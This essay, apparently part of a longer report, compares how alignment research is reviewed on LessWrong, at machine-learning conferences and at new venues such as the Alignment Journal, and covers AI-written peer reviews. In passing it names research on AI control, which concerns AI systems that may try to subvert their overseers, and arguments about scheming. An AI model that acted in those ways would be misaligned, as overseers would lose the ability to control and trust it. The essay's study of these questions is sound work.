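Raemon considered prizes a patch for a deeper problem. People had little reason to write a careful review because it soon disappeared among the comments, where someone reading the post years later might never see it. Since the round on 2023 posts, a review with at least 10 karma appears in brief beside the post wherever the site features it. That round's winner was a paper on AI control, research on keeping AI systems safe even if they try to subvert their overseers. Its entry on the Best of LessWrong page includes an objection from John Wentworth, who had written *The Case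 Against AI Control Research*.

LessWrong can show the main objection to a post next to its title. Journals may publish critical letters, but they rarely do this. An objection needs enough upvotes to appear there, so a correct but unpopular criticism can still go unseen.

### Betting on the results

LessWrong has also tried to keep the Review in people's minds all year by attaching prediction markets to posts. Traders buy "yes" or "no" shares on whether a post will finish in the top fifty of its year's round. If a winning share pays $1, a price of 30 cents for a "yes" share implies that traders put the chance at about 30%.

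These forecasts could give readers an estimate of a post's lasting value a year or more before the vote. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the forecasts with the results. Someone could make one by checking whether about 30% of the posts given a 30% chance of reaching the top fifty did so.

Calibration alone would be too easy a test. Only 50 of the 6,264 posts from 2023 made the list, so a forecaster who gave each post a 0.8% chance would have been calibrated but would not have helped anyone choose what to read. The markets would also have to do better than a simple forecast from each post's karma. Even then, they would predict what LessWrong's voters will like, so a trader who has found a serious mistake in a post makes money only if the voters notice it too.

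### The first debate about an alignment review

In February 2020, Raemon looked back on the first round and raised the idea of a separate review for alignment research. It might cover work from outside the Alignment Forum, because much of the field's most important progress could be happening elsewhere. If so, Raemon thought it would be useful for the forum's members to find out.

Rohin Shah, then at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, opposed this. He saw two very different approaches to AI safety, one that he called "MIRI-rationalist", a name he admitted was uncharitable, and one shared by more or less everyone else. He thought the forum mostly represented the first, and that neither side understood well why the other's work might be useful. If so, one side's ratings of the other's research would have little to do with its value, and newcomers might still rely on them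 when deciding where to work.

Shah's evidence was a rough count of participants. CHAI had about ten graduate students and several other researchers, but he considered only himself and Daniel Filan part of the Alignment Forum. He could name one person from OpenAI's safety team, Paul Christiano, and one from DeepMind, Richard Ngo. The forum had been trying to attract such people for more than a year, so the low participation was fairly strong evidence that it did not yet represent the whole field.

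Raemon compared the proposal to GiveWell, which ranks charities by its own criteria, whether or not the charities share them. Donors who care about the same things can use the ranking, and others can ignore it. Shah thought the comparison failed because charities should answer to their donors, while research on existential risk "should be accountable to reality". He did not think a forum review was a good substitute for reality, and compared it to having biologists decide whether to publish every physics paper.

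Shah acknowledged that this comparison was exaggerated. Raemon pointed out that a forum review couldn't stop anyone from publishing, and that it would be more like biologists starting an odd physics journal. Shah answered that physics already has other journals, whereas nobody publicly evaluated the safety work of CHAI, OpenAI or DeepMind by the standards of AI safety. The first review to do so would gain authority among non-experts, however modestly its organisers described it. This was his best argument, because it doesn't depend on which side is right about alignment.

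Another commenter asked why it would be harmful for one group to recommend a paper to its own members, and why Shah couldn't simply argue against ideas he thought were wrong. Shah had little objection to recommendations but worried about rankings, which more people would read and trust. He said he did argue against such ideas when he had time. In his experience, though, people rarely abandoned the first view of the field they adopted, so what they read first mattered a great deal.

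Raemon wanted to bring more people from each organisation into the process, perhaps through a short survey for researchers who disliked arguing on the internet. Raemon also had doubts about a ranked list for alignment and suggested that prizes could wait a decade or more. Shah expected most of the researchers who weren't taking part to decide that the review wasn't worth their time, whatever the voting system.

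In the same discussion, one participant said they had voted against a 2018 essay mainly because of what they believed about its author's conduct. They considered the essay mediocre but thought that honouring it would send a terrible message. An organiser replied that the participant had done nothing wrong, since the ballot had asked for one overall judgement on what belonged in the book, and hoped to separate truth, usefulness and effects on reputation in the next round. In January 2021 a user polled readers on how likely 26 claims from the 2019 posts were to be true. But the main ballot still gives each post a single number, so a low score may reflect an error, a dull subject or dislike of the author.

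### Asking alignment researchers to try it

The LessWrong team returned to the idea in January 2023. Many people had told the team that the field needed more review, and the team suggested they start with the 88 alignment posts nominated in that year's round. The team hoped the Annual Review could serve as a "test bed and bandaid" until something better existed. The team hesitated to set up an official system because alignment researchers did not yet agree on what good work looked like.

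In that discussion, Shah doubted that forum commenters would engage with technical details. He agreed that much alignment writing was confused or stated its points without arguing for them, but he didn't think reviewers would catch these problems unless they reasoned better than the authors. He expected them to repeat familiar disagreements about whether a line of research was worth pursuing. Reviewers would also need to know enough machine learning to judge the details of a paper, and he thought the typical commenter didn't. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, said he felt the same way about an Alignment Forum review.

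One participant suggested splitting each review into two parts, one on the importance of the research and one on its methods. The participant thought academic referees covered both, while the forums had plenty of discussion of importance but little of methods. Shah broadly agreed, and said academic referees put most of their effort into the details. They usually deal with importance in a sentence, because their field has already decided which problems matter. Alignment researchers haven't, which may explain why their reviews keep returning to the argument over which problems matter.

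Another participant found a flaw in Shah's reasoning, noting that a reviewer doesn't have to make fewer mistakes than the author, only different ones. Shah accepted that he had overstated his case but still predicted that reviewers would miss the errors.

An organiser thought the critics' position was self-defeating, because if Shah and Shlegeris could see that posts were confused, they could presumably write reviews explaining why. The organiser also suggested that people could do a little more for the Review each year, and that a review exposing deep disagreement would be informative. Shah replied that everybody already knew about the disagreement. He had written several technical reviews as comments in the previous six months, and he gave private feedback on papers he found promising. Making that feedback public would take perhaps ten times as much work, because he would have to explain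 it to readers with very different backgrounds and hold himself to a higher standard.

The organiser conceded, rightly, it seems, that a detailed check is probably most useful soon after publication, when the author still remembers the work and others haven't built on it. Two years later, readers can better judge whether the work mattered. The organiser still wanted somebody to have examined all the fiddly parts of a post before the site honoured it. This sometimes happens in a private document before publication, the organiser noted, but the Annual Review has no step that ensures it.

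Later rounds partly support Shah's prediction. In January 2026 the organisers wrote in *Deeper reviews for the top 15 of the 2024 review* that they were extending the discussion phase because the leading posts needed more thorough evaluation. They particularly wanted critical reviews. Their list seems to show reviewers for only four of the top fifteen posts. An organiser later said that not many reviews had influenced their own vote.

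Other evidence favours the Review. After the first round, an organiser reported substantially changing their mind because of several reviews, and Raemon reported the same effect from Wentworth's criticism of AI control. Some failures also occur because critics never use the process. After the vote on 2019 posts, a commenter under *2019 review voting results* told a critic of one post that they should have posted their objection as a review, where voters would have seen it.

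The team has widened the Review in the way that worried Shah in 2020. Since the round on 2023 posts, users have been able to nominate work from almost anywhere on the web, including arXiv papers, if they write a short review explaining its relevance. Raemon argued that the forums should deal with the whole literature on AI risk because so much of it appears elsewhere. LessWrong's voters can now rank a paper whose authors have never used the site and may not know about the vote.

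## Posts compared with preprints and conference papers

LessWrong's voters can now rank papers from arXiv. An author may also post a result on a forum first, then rewrite it as a preprint and submit it to a conference, as Nanda did with his finding about Othello. In machine learning, conferences such as NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML do most of the reviewing that journals do in other sciences. Some research appears instead on an AI company's own research blog, such as Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread.

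The table compares the four routes. Its entries on conferences mostly follow NeurIPS 2021, whose organisers described their timetable and forms in a later paper, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*

| | Forum post | Laboratory blog | arXiv preprint | Conference paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to publication | Immediate for established users | Whenever the laboratory approves it | Usually a few days | Four months from deadline to decision |
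| Who checks | Any reader who wants to | Colleagues and readers the laboratory picks | Volunteer moderators | Usually three or four referees and an area chair |
| What they check | Whatever interests them | Whatever the laboratory asks for | Subject and basic scholarly form | Originality, quality, clarity and significance |
| What becomes public | The post, its votes and its comments | The finished article | Every version of the paper | Accepted papers, often with their reviews |
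| Cost to the author | Writing it and answering comments | Internal approval | Writing in the form of a paper; some newcomers need an endorsement | Preparing a full paper, answering referees and probably being turned down |
| Permanence | Editable, on one organisation's site | Editable, on the company's site | Numbered versions with mirror copies | A fixed text in the proceedings |

Authors can combine these routes. Machine-learning conferences generally let them post a preprint during review, so readers can see the work even if a decision takes four months.

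In October 2025 arXiv announced that its computer-science section would take survey articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had reviewed and accepted them. arXiv attributed the change to a flood of such papers, which language models had made quick and easy to write. The change probably affects alignment researchers more than most, because conceptual arguments and literature surveys are two of the main kinds of forum post. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* would presumably count as a position paper, and the *Shallow Review* as a survey. Researchers can still post such work on a forum immediately, but they can't count on adding an arXiv copy, which was the easiest remedy for the forums' weak archiving.

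### Grokking, from post to conference paper

One of Nanda's projects went through nearly all of these stages, and he later reviewed the result himself. It was about grokking, in which a neural network first memorises its training examples but fails on new ones. Long after its training score has stopped improving, it quickly learns to solve the new ones.

*A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (Nanda and Lieberum, 2022) studied a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, that had learned to add modulo 113. This works like adding hours on a clock, except that the count returns to 0 when it reaches 113, so 100 plus 50 is 37. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all of these right, but needed about 10,000 passes through the data before it could solve the rest.

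Nanda worked out the network's method from its internal settings. It treats numbers as angles. For a whole number k, let w = 2πk/113. The network computes the sine and cosine of wa and wb, then combines them with identities from school trigonometry, such as

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).

It then scores each possible answer c based on cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the right answer.

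A single value of k would barely separate the right answer from some wrong ones. With k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 gets a cosine of 0.998, almost as high as the right answer. With k = 35, the same wrong answer gets about −0.99. The network added up the results for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and only the right answer scored 1 on all five.

Most of this was already in the August 2022 post. Nanda reported that a formula built from the five waves accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. The network's error went down when he replaced the real scores with the formula's, which would be surprising if the formula had missed something important. The later paper gives the same figures.

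Nanda also gave each main part of *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* its own epistemic status. He felt "pretty confident" that he had fully reverse-engineered the network, was less sure why its method develops during training, and warned that his general explanation of grokking could easily be totally wrong. He linked to a notebook with the code and ended with a list of experiments for others to try.

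The 18 comments were mostly questions and suggestions. One reader noticed that a sentence about the error on unseen data had "low" instead of "high", and the text has been corrected. Another argued that the sudden change was just a side effect of AdamW, the training method. This reader imagined a model with 100 weights that each memorise one example and a single weight that holds the general rule. In January 2023 the reader corrected themselves publicly, which referees seldom have a chance to do. A note added above the comment withdrew the argument because the reader had wrongly assumed that training would protect the general weight more strongly than the others.

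#### What the paper added

The preprint, *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023), followed in January 2023, about five months after the post. Its contribution statement describes much of the extra work. Lawrence Chan tested how far the results held for other random starting points, network designs, prime numbers and methods of discouraging memorisation. Jess Smith also ran experiments with different starting points and designs. Jacob Steinhardt suggested organising the paper around "progress measures", quantities that change smoothly before a seemingly sudden jump in performance.

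Nanda had found two of these measures. Restricted loss is the network's error when using only the five key frequencies. Excluded loss is its error on the training data with those frequencies removed. Removing them should increase the error only slightly if the network has just memorised the answers, and by more as it comes to rely on the general method.

The measures split training into three phases:

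- The network memorises the training data during roughly the first 1,400 passes.
- It gradually builds the trigonometric method between 1,400 and 9,400, while still failing on new problems.
- It clears out the memorised answers between 9,400 and 14,000, and only then does its performance on new problems jump.

The network learns the general method well before its test score shows a change. The post had already described the smooth progress underlying the jump in test score, including the excluded-loss measurements. The paper explained the process more clearly and gave better evidence that the explanation applied to more than one network.

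ICLR accepted the paper by Nanda and colleagues for an oral presentation and marked it "top 25%". According to Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2023 Venue Overview*, the conference received 4,955 submissions, accepted 1,575 and gave 280 that label.

#### Nanda's own verdict

Nanda reviewed both versions in a comment under *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* for the Annual Review of 2022 posts. He was proud of the work and thought its main value was proving that researchers could recover an unexpected algorithm from a trained network. He said that preparing the paper for ICLR had made the writing, ideas and experiments much better and clearer, but he credited this largely to Chan's skills. He also found academic conventions tedious and regretted that some of the more interesting speculation had ended up in an appendix.

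He was unsure whether the submission had been worth it. It made the work look more legitimate and made it easier to cite. But he thought that probably less than half of the benefit in drawing people into interpretability came from ICLR. He thought a Twitter thread with about 300,000 views had done much more to make people aware of the work. The paper collected over 100 citations in less than a year, though he considered many of them routine references to show that the field existed.

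Nanda also thought people overrated the results. His techniques were specific to modular addition and not very useful on real models, and grokking needed just the right amount of data and a lot of repeated training. A conference decision would have come too early to take account of how people later used the paper. As an author, he is not a neutral judge of its influence, but these criticisms are more credible because they go against his interest.

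His account doesn't separate what the referees contributed from what writing a paper contributed. Chan's checks on other networks would have been just as useful in an unrefereed preprint. The case is good evidence that turning a post into a paper can improve it, but weaker evidence for the value of the referees' reports.

The central finding has held up. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, treats grokking as the setting where researchers have most fully demonstrated progress measures. It also describes later work by Varma and colleagues, who explained grokking as a competition between a mechanism that memorises and a more efficient one that generalises. Their theory correctly predicted two new effects, including "ungrokking", in which a network that has learned to generalise loses the ability.

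### Giving the same paper to two committees

Approval by a conference means more if another set of referees would have made the same decision. NeurIPS has twice tested this directly.

In 2014 the NeurIPS chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, randomly chose about 10% of the submissions and sent each one to two independent committees. Before they had the results, Cortes guessed that the committees would disagree on 25% of the papers, and Lawrence guessed 20%. The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment with more papers. They didn't tell the referees about it, and asked authors to answer each committee separately.

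| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the analysis | 166 | 882 |
| Accepted by both committees | 22 | 99 |
| Accepted by only one | 43 | 203 |
| Accepted by neither | 101 | 580 |
| Disagreement | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected by chance | 37.5% | 35.1% |

The last row shows how often the committees would disagree if they decided at random. If each accepts a share p of the papers, they disagree on a paper with probability 2p(1 − p). In 2021 the average acceptance rate was 22.7%, which gives 2 × 0.227 × 0.773, or 35.1%. The real committees disagreed only about a third less often than that.

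In 2021, the two NeurIPS committees agreed on 77% of the papers, but most of those were papers neither accepted. Of the papers one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6%. If NeurIPS had run the whole process again, about half of the accepted papers would have been different.

The committees agreed even less about which papers to highlight. In 2021 one committee chose 29 of the duplicated papers for an oral or "spotlight" presentation and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Readers should therefore be careful with labels such as the grokking paper's "top 25%", although ICLR is a different conference and may choose its highlights differently.

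#### Why referees disagree

In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) split each of the 2014 scores into three parts: a quality that all referees perceive, the referee's general harshness or generosity, and the referee's own opinion of the particular paper. The estimated variances of these parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. After correcting for harshness, shared quality accounted for 1.28/(1.28 + 1.27), or about 50%, of the variation, and referees' own opinions accounted for the rest.

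Some of that opinion may still be useful, because referees judge importance and originality as well as whether an argument holds, and experts can reasonably disagree about which problems matter. Cortes and Lawrence also pointed out that consistent decisions can still be wrong. Two committees that accepted whichever papers had the most references would agree perfectly, even though the number of references is a bad way to choose papers.

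Cortes and Lawrence also looked at citations seven years after the 2014 conference. For 414 accepted papers, the correlation between referees' scores and later citations was 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero. But among the 680 rejected papers they traced to later publication, higher scores went with more citations. They concluded that the 2014 process was good at identifying weak papers and poor at identifying good ones. Citations measure attention better than truth, so these results are some evidence of how well referees judge importance, but much weaker evidence of how well they judge correctness.

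There is less evidence on correctness. After the 2021 experiment, Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the chairs who had handled papers with conflicting decisions to explain the conflict. In 48% of the responses, the chairs called the paper a borderline case with no real disagreement. In 45% they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee was right. Some chairs said that one committee had found closely related earlier work, an incorrect proof or a flaw in the method that the other had missed.

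Such an error rarely changed the final outcome. The conference planned to accept a duplicated paper if either committee recommended it, unless the other found a "fatal flaw". Under this exception, it rejected four of the 203 papers that only one committee had accepted. The true number of serious mistakes may be higher, because nobody knows how many flaws both committees missed.

Acceptance doesn't certify that anybody checked a proof. Referees rated their confidence from 1 to 5 on the review form, and a referee could choose 3, meaning "fairly confident", without having carefully checked the mathematics or other details. They also had to give a single overall score, so an average of 7 is hard to interpret for much the same reason as a post's karma.

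None of this shows that the forums do better. The conference measured how inconsistent its decisions were and published the result, but nobody seems to have sent forum posts to two separate groups of readers and compared their decisions.

### More papers, longer reviews and machine referees

NeurIPS submissions grew from 1,678 in 2014 to 9,122 in 2021, but the conference's experiments in those two years showed no clear change in how consistently it reviewed papers.

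In *The Review Lottery*, Huang (2026) tried to extend the comparison to ICLR, where submissions rose from 489 in 2017 to 11,663 in 2025. ICLR had not sent papers to two committees, so Huang, an independent researcher, used public scores to estimate how much of the variation in scores came from the referees, then simulated a second committee for each paper. The two committees disagreed on about 20% to 25% of papers, with no reliable upward trend.

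Those percentages may be too low. Excluding withdrawn papers, the actual disagreement at NeurIPS 2021 was 26.6%, while Huang's method gave 21.9% when it assumed four referees per paper. The public ICLR scores were also recorded after the referees discussed the papers, so the method can count a compromise as independent agreement. The preprint is therefore useful evidence against a large decline, but it can't rule out a modest one.

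#### How people judge a review

To get better reviews, a venue needs some way to recognise them. Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues, in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, tested how well people could do this at NeurIPS 2022. They took 10 reviews of 200 to 300 words and padded them to 600 to 850 words with repeated instructions and text copied from the papers' abstracts. The additions gave no new information about the papers' merits.

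They then had half of 458 referees rate an original review and the other half rate a padded version. On a seven-point scale, the originals averaged 3.73 and the padded versions 4.29. Referees also rated the padded versions higher on specific criteria such as constructiveness and understanding. Because the team assigned the reviews at random, padding is a convincing explanation for the difference.

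Authors in the study also rated reviews of their own papers, giving an average of 4.65 to reviews that recommended acceptance and 3.24 to those that recommended rejection. The team still found a bias when it compared pairs of reviews that other people had rated similarly. This comparison is less conclusive than the experiment with padded reviews, because the paired reviews may have differed in other ways, but it suggests that a venue shouldn't choose its best referees by asking authors how satisfied they were.

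The same problems could affect the forums. Voters may reward a long comment for looking thorough, and the Annual Review's organisers pay prizes for good reviews. But nobody ran the experiment on LessWrong users, so the size of any such bias there is unknown.

#### Referees who use language models

Conferences also have to deal with referees who use language models to help write their reviews. Huang cites an estimate that models had substantially modified about 10.6% of the sentences in ICLR 2024 reviews. This is a share of sentences, not of reviews, and it is too old to describe current practice.

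By 2026 some conferences were setting rules for AI use in peer review and testing official AI assistance. The team planning the Alignment journal surveyed these efforts while deciding how it would use AI. ICML 2026 asked authors and referees to choose between two policies. One banned language models, and the other let referees use them to understand a paper and polish a review, but not to judge the paper. About 40% of referees strongly preferred the ban, and about 30% strongly preferred the looser rule.

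ICLR 2025 tried giving referees private feedback on their draft reviews. A model examined more than 20,000 randomly selected reviews for vague comments, rude language and objections that the paper had already answered. Of the referees who received suggestions, 27% revised their reviews. People who compared the versions without knowing which was which preferred the revised one 89% of the time. These results are encouraging, but clearer reviews don't necessarily lead to better decisions.

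The AAAI-26 conference had an AI system write a review of each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review. The reviews were clearly labeled as AI-generated and had no score or recommendation. They cost less than $1 per paper and took under 24 hours to produce, compared with more than two months for the first reviews at NeurIPS 2021.

The organisers received 5,834 responses to a survey about the AI reviews. Respondents rated these above the human reviews on six of nine measures, with some of the largest differences in finding technical errors and raising points nobody had considered. Among the referees, 46.6% said the AI had caught problems that people would struggle to catch, 49.4% said it had missed things people would notice, and only 13.8% said it had changed their evaluation. The AI's typical faults were poor judgement of novelty and importance, too much attention to minor points,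 wordiness and occasional misreading.

The favourable ratings should be discounted somewhat, given how much useless text raised the ratings of padded reviews. Any authors among the respondents may also have rated a review more generously because it couldn't recommend rejecting their paper. But the reported strengths and weaknesses are consistent with each other. A machine that checks every equation for a dollar would help most with correctness, which forum comments cover unevenly. It would help much less with judging importance, and could repeat old work to an author without identifying it as old.

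### Why alignment researchers skip conferences

Alignment researchers on the forums have given several reasons for not submitting their work to peer-reviewed venues. A decision within four months counts as quick. Few referees know the field well, so their reports may concentrate on side issues, and some referees put little effort into them. Many alignment researchers have also never learned to write the kind of paper that machine-learning conferences accept. Doctoral students spend much of their first year or two learning to do this, and independent researchers may have nobody to teach them.

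The complaint that formal publication is slow is accurate, though a preprint removes most of the delay for readers. The delay matters more to authors who need a decision before applying for a job or want criticism while there is still time to change direction. Authors can get criticism on a forum within hours, as Belrose and Pope did.

The shortage of expert referees is harder to assess. Nobody seems to have measured it, and conferences have accepted plenty of work that interests alignment researchers, including the papers on Othello, grokking, sparse autoencoders and illegible reasoning. But these papers all report experiments, which a machine-learning referee can judge without sharing the author's views on AI risk. A conceptual paper about scheming would be more likely to get a referee who considers the question premature. Half the variation in scores comes from personal opinion, so the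 choice of referee could determine whether such a paper is accepted.

For many papers, the harm of rejection also outweighs the value of what authors learn from it. When two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers in 2021, a paper that one committee rejected had a 14.9% chance of being accepted by the other. Authors' median estimate of their own paper's chance of acceptance was about 70%, but only around a quarter of papers got in. A researcher who expects to succeed and receives three dismissive reports may reasonably decide to spend the next month on research rather than on another submission.

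#### The case for writing for referees

Other forum users think this decision is often a mistake. They argue that authors can easily convince themselves they are making progress when a knowledgeable referee would quickly see that the work is incomplete or repeats published work. Writing for strangers also makes authors explain steps that their friends would fill in for themselves. Authors who never learn to do this can publish on a forum but not at a conference.

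One defence of current practice is that alignment researchers already get good comments on drafts from colleagues. *A Pragmatic Vision* had 16 such readers. But people tend to ask those who already share their approach, since criticism from anyone else is unpleasant and harder to use. The field could then divide into groups that each feel good about their own research and never answer the others' objections.

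Outsiders have made a similar complaint about novelty. In one discussion, a reader without a technical background pointed to "semiotic physics", a forum project that applied ideas from the study of complex systems to language models. The reader objected that participants wrote as if their ideas were new. That is only one person's impression, but voters who read mostly the same literature are badly placed to catch this kind of mistake.

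Referees only sometimes catch a lack of novelty, as the split decisions at NeurIPS showed. But an editor or area chair can look for a reviewer from another field, while on a forum such a person has to come across the post. This gives a conference an advantage when novelty is in doubt, as long as its organisers know whom to ask.

Authors can get some of the benefit without the full process by writing a proper paper, putting it on arXiv and submitting it to a venue for the first round of reports, then deciding whether the remaining revisions are worth their time. The grokking case supports writing a proper paper in particular, since much of the improvement came from testing the work on more networks and explaining it clearly. An author who stops at the preprint misses the referees' objections, but may already have found several of the same problems.

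arXiv now requires conceptual arguments and surveys to pass peer review before they are posted. People who write them therefore depend more than experimenters do on finding a venue whose referees understand the subject. If they can't find one, they have little reason to publish outside the forum.

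## Reviewed venues built by forum researchers

Some researchers who use the forums have tried to build venues with referees who understand conceptual work. They began with the Proceedings of ILIAD, a conference series on mathematical alignment research. The Proceedings became a trial run for the Alignment Journal, a full peer-reviewed journal that Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay announced in 2026.

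### What the founders think forums lack

The founders like how fast forums are, but they complain that only the most popular posts get close attention from experts, and that this attention follows trends, so a careful post on an unfashionable subject may get none. People outside the field also can't easily tell which posts have survived scrutiny. The Alignment Journal team added that universities treat forum review as informal, so experts get little reward for doing it. Formal publications help researchers advance their careers, and people who explain AI risk to the public prefer to cite peer-reviewed work.

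Proceedings of ILIAD (2025) describes academics and alignment researchers as having a low opinion of each other. Some academics consider alignment work sloppy and ignorant of earlier literature. Some alignment researchers think academics work too slowly, avoid the hard problems and won't criticise misleading work in public. The ILIAD organisers saw substantial truth in many of these complaints and wanted a venue both groups would use.

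The founders offered no measurements to support their point about uneven attention, but it is consistent with what happened on the forum, where the thread on counting arguments drew many comments while other posts needed a special review pilot.

### The first Proceedings of ILIAD

About 120 people attended the first ILIAD conference, which ran from 28 August to 3 September 2024. The organisers then took more than eight months to review and publish nine workshop papers. They called the delay "silly" and thought two months should be the maximum.

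The organisers required each submitter to review two other manuscripts, assigned at random, so that every new paper brought in roughly as many reviews as it needed. But people often had to review work outside their expertise, and the organisers found it hard to apply a consistent standard. They had little experience of running a review process, and the work was a heavy burden on people with other main priorities.

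The organisers had worried most about getting too few submissions, but they got enough and thought the overall quality was good. This is some evidence of demand for such a venue. It is weaker evidence that the reviews worked, because the organisers were judging their own project and many reviewers didn't know the subject.

Because reviewers were assigned at random, they had not chosen a paper out of interest in its subject, as forum commenters do, or been picked for their knowledge of it, as chosen referees are. Even without random assignment, it is harder to match reviewers to suitable papers when a whole batch is reviewed together. The Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026), which publishes the papers of a machine-learning conference, announced in October 2026 that it would accept submissions all year. Its organisers explained that assigning all reviewers at the same time had meant choosing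 them partly for their availability.

### What changed in the second issue

The second issue accompanied the ODYSSEY conference of August 2025. The organisers aimed to finish reviews within two months and planned to post manuscripts publicly during review. Anyone could send the editor an unsolicited review. Authors could still publish the same work elsewhere. The organisers hosted no public comments because they didn't have time to moderate them.

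They also offered to pay reviewers $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one, whether or not the review favoured the paper. The cost came to about $850 per paper, based on an average of 2.5 reviews per paper and $300 per review, plus $100 for a published summary by a reviewer.

The first reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slow to answer authors after the conference. The organisers suggested that payment might need to depend on the whole discussion, though they acknowledged that the conference deadline could explain the early speed. When they described these results in 2026, they had not yet paid the reviewers or surveyed them about the scheme. They had also offered money to all the reviewers, so there was no unpaid group for comparison, and the second issue provides little evidence about whether payment works.

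### Reviewer abstracts

The summaries are the more promising part of the experiment. Referees may spend days on a paper, but if their reports stay private, readers learn only that the venue accepted it. So the organisers asked one reviewer of each accepted paper to write a reviewer abstract, a short guide published beside the authors' abstract. The instructions suggested 150 to 500 words on the paper's contents, strengths, weaknesses and relation to earlier work. They discouraged overall verdicts. A reviewer who thought part of a paper was weak had to describe the fault so that readers could judge it for themselves.

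One example concerns Aryeh Brill's paper on how AI systems gain general abilities as they grow. Brill imagined a system that divides a fixed capacity between circuits that each serve one task and circuits that help with every task but use more capacity. He reports in the abstract that general capabilities "emerge abruptly" once the system reaches a certain size.

The reviewer, Rif A. Saurous, explained that the model calculates the best division of capacity at each size. Nothing in it learns, and it leaves out training, data supply and computing power. Saurous added that the paper doesn't explain why so many general circuits appear suddenly above the threshold, and that nobody yet knows which parameter values are realistic. A reader of Brill's abstract alone might have mistaken the threshold for a prediction about real training runs.

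Reviewers can also use their abstracts to assess a paper's novelty, which neither karma nor acceptance alone shows. An anonymous reviewer described the main result of a paper by John Dunbar and Scott Aaronson as a fairly straightforward extension of known results, but still useful. Daniel Alexander Herrmann, reviewing Abram Demski's paper on decision theory, warned that readers "expecting novel mathematical results may find the proofs anticlimactic". He thought Demski's definition of a fair decision problem was perhaps more significant than the theorems.

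A guide like this would have saved newcomers from reading much of the thread on counting arguments. But the organisers chose the three examples themselves, and they may be better than average. Authors also have some power over the wording, because they can withdraw the paper if they and the reviewers can't agree. This gives a reviewer who wants the paper published a reason to soften a criticism. The organisers had expected conflict over the wording but saw very little, which could mean that the abstracts were fair or that reviewers avoided conflict.

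Rejected papers don't get a reviewer abstract at all. Readers of the preprint may never learn what the referees found wrong with it.

### How the Alignment Journal plans to review papers

The ILIAD organisers had imagined the ideal review as a forum discussion with a few changes. Only people with relevant expertise would take part, an editor would moderate in private, and the public would get a summary at the end. The Alignment Journal follows this design fairly closely.

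The journal's eight senior editors control scholarly decisions. One of them usually recruits an action editor to lead the review of a manuscript. If the manuscript passes an initial check, the journal lists it publicly so that researchers can volunteer to review it. Editors also look for reviewers themselves, and typically invite at most one whom the author suggested. Volunteers must meet the same standard of expertise as other reviewers. Volunteer reviewing has precedents, including PeerJ's *List of manuscripts available for review volunteers*, where authors choose whether to take part and an offer to review doesn't guarantee an invitation.

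Reviewers stay anonymous during the discussion so that junior researchers can criticise senior ones without fear of reprisal. If the journal accepts the paper, it publishes the reviewers' names by default, which gives them credit. The public listing has a drawback for authors, since anyone can notice that a paper went under review and was never published. The team said most of the feedback on this had been positive.

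Volunteer reviewers restore the forum's main advantage, that people review what interests them, but they may be friends or rivals of the author. The Alignment Journal team argued that the resulting bias is probably smaller than with reviewers whom authors suggest, which seems right as long as editors check for conflicts.

#### AI tools for editors

The Alignment Journal lets authors and reviewers use language models freely but holds them responsible for the result, a looser rule than LessWrong's labelling requirement. The journal's team preferred to build tools that participants couldn't easily replicate, but made an exception for the initial check, where editors face submissions that vary widely in quality.

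The team is working on a system for that check, meant to find errors that an editor can quickly confirm. If it proves accurate, the journal may send flagged manuscripts straight back to their authors, who could resubmit after considering the criticism. Editors will probably also see scores from software that detects plagiarism and machine-written text, but only as a prompt to look more closely.

Another tool will suggest reviewers, including people in neighbouring fields whom the editors don't know. This is a sensible use of a language model because editors can quickly dismiss a bad suggestion. The journal may also buy specialised AI reports at about $30 each. It expects to withhold them until the human reviewers have filed their own, so that one report doesn't influence all the others.

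The AAAI-26 pilot gives some reason to expect these reports to catch technical errors. The evidence on overall judgement is more limited. The Unjournal, which commissions evaluations of research, compared human and AI ratings of roughly 33 to 45 papers. Ratings from the strongest models agreed with human ratings about as well as the humans agreed with each other, but the team called the results very preliminary.

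### What the journal will accept

The Alignment Journal judges papers mainly on three criteria:

- Correctness means that the claims are worthy of belief. Proofs and methods must be sound, and a serious caveat belongs somewhere prominent, such as the abstract.
- Insight means that the paper advances a principled understanding of intelligent systems. A better benchmark score doesn't usually count. A synthesis of known results can, because the journal doesn't insist on strict novelty.
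- Value means that the paper is the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now. Being useful to someone, someday, is not enough.

The standard for value is unusually demanding, and qualified reviewers are most likely to disagree about whether a paper meets it. NeurIPS referees often disagreed, and reviewers for a new journal in a divided field are unlikely to agree much more often.

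The journal also wants claims that would still matter if a particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared. A theorem qualifies, and so does "a conceptual argument precise enough to be wrong". Editors reject the following without review:

- interpretability results that report what someone found in a model, without a formal claim about what such findings can establish
- tests of a model's capabilities or tendencies with no theoretical or conceptual advance
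- benchmark and dataset papers
- training techniques judged mainly by performance
- work on attacks and defences that doesn't engage with theory
- agendas and position essays without a strong technical or conceptual contribution
- surveys without deep synthesis

These rules would exclude a good deal of the best forum research. The journal welcomes negative results, but its examples are mostly theoretical, such as impossibility theorems and counterexamples to claimed guarantees. DeepMind's negative result on sparse autoencoders, by contrast, concerned one task on one model. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* would also have difficulty passing the initial check, since it rests on a team's experience and a set of cases. But a careful version of the counting argument for scheming, which Turner asked for, would suit the journal well.

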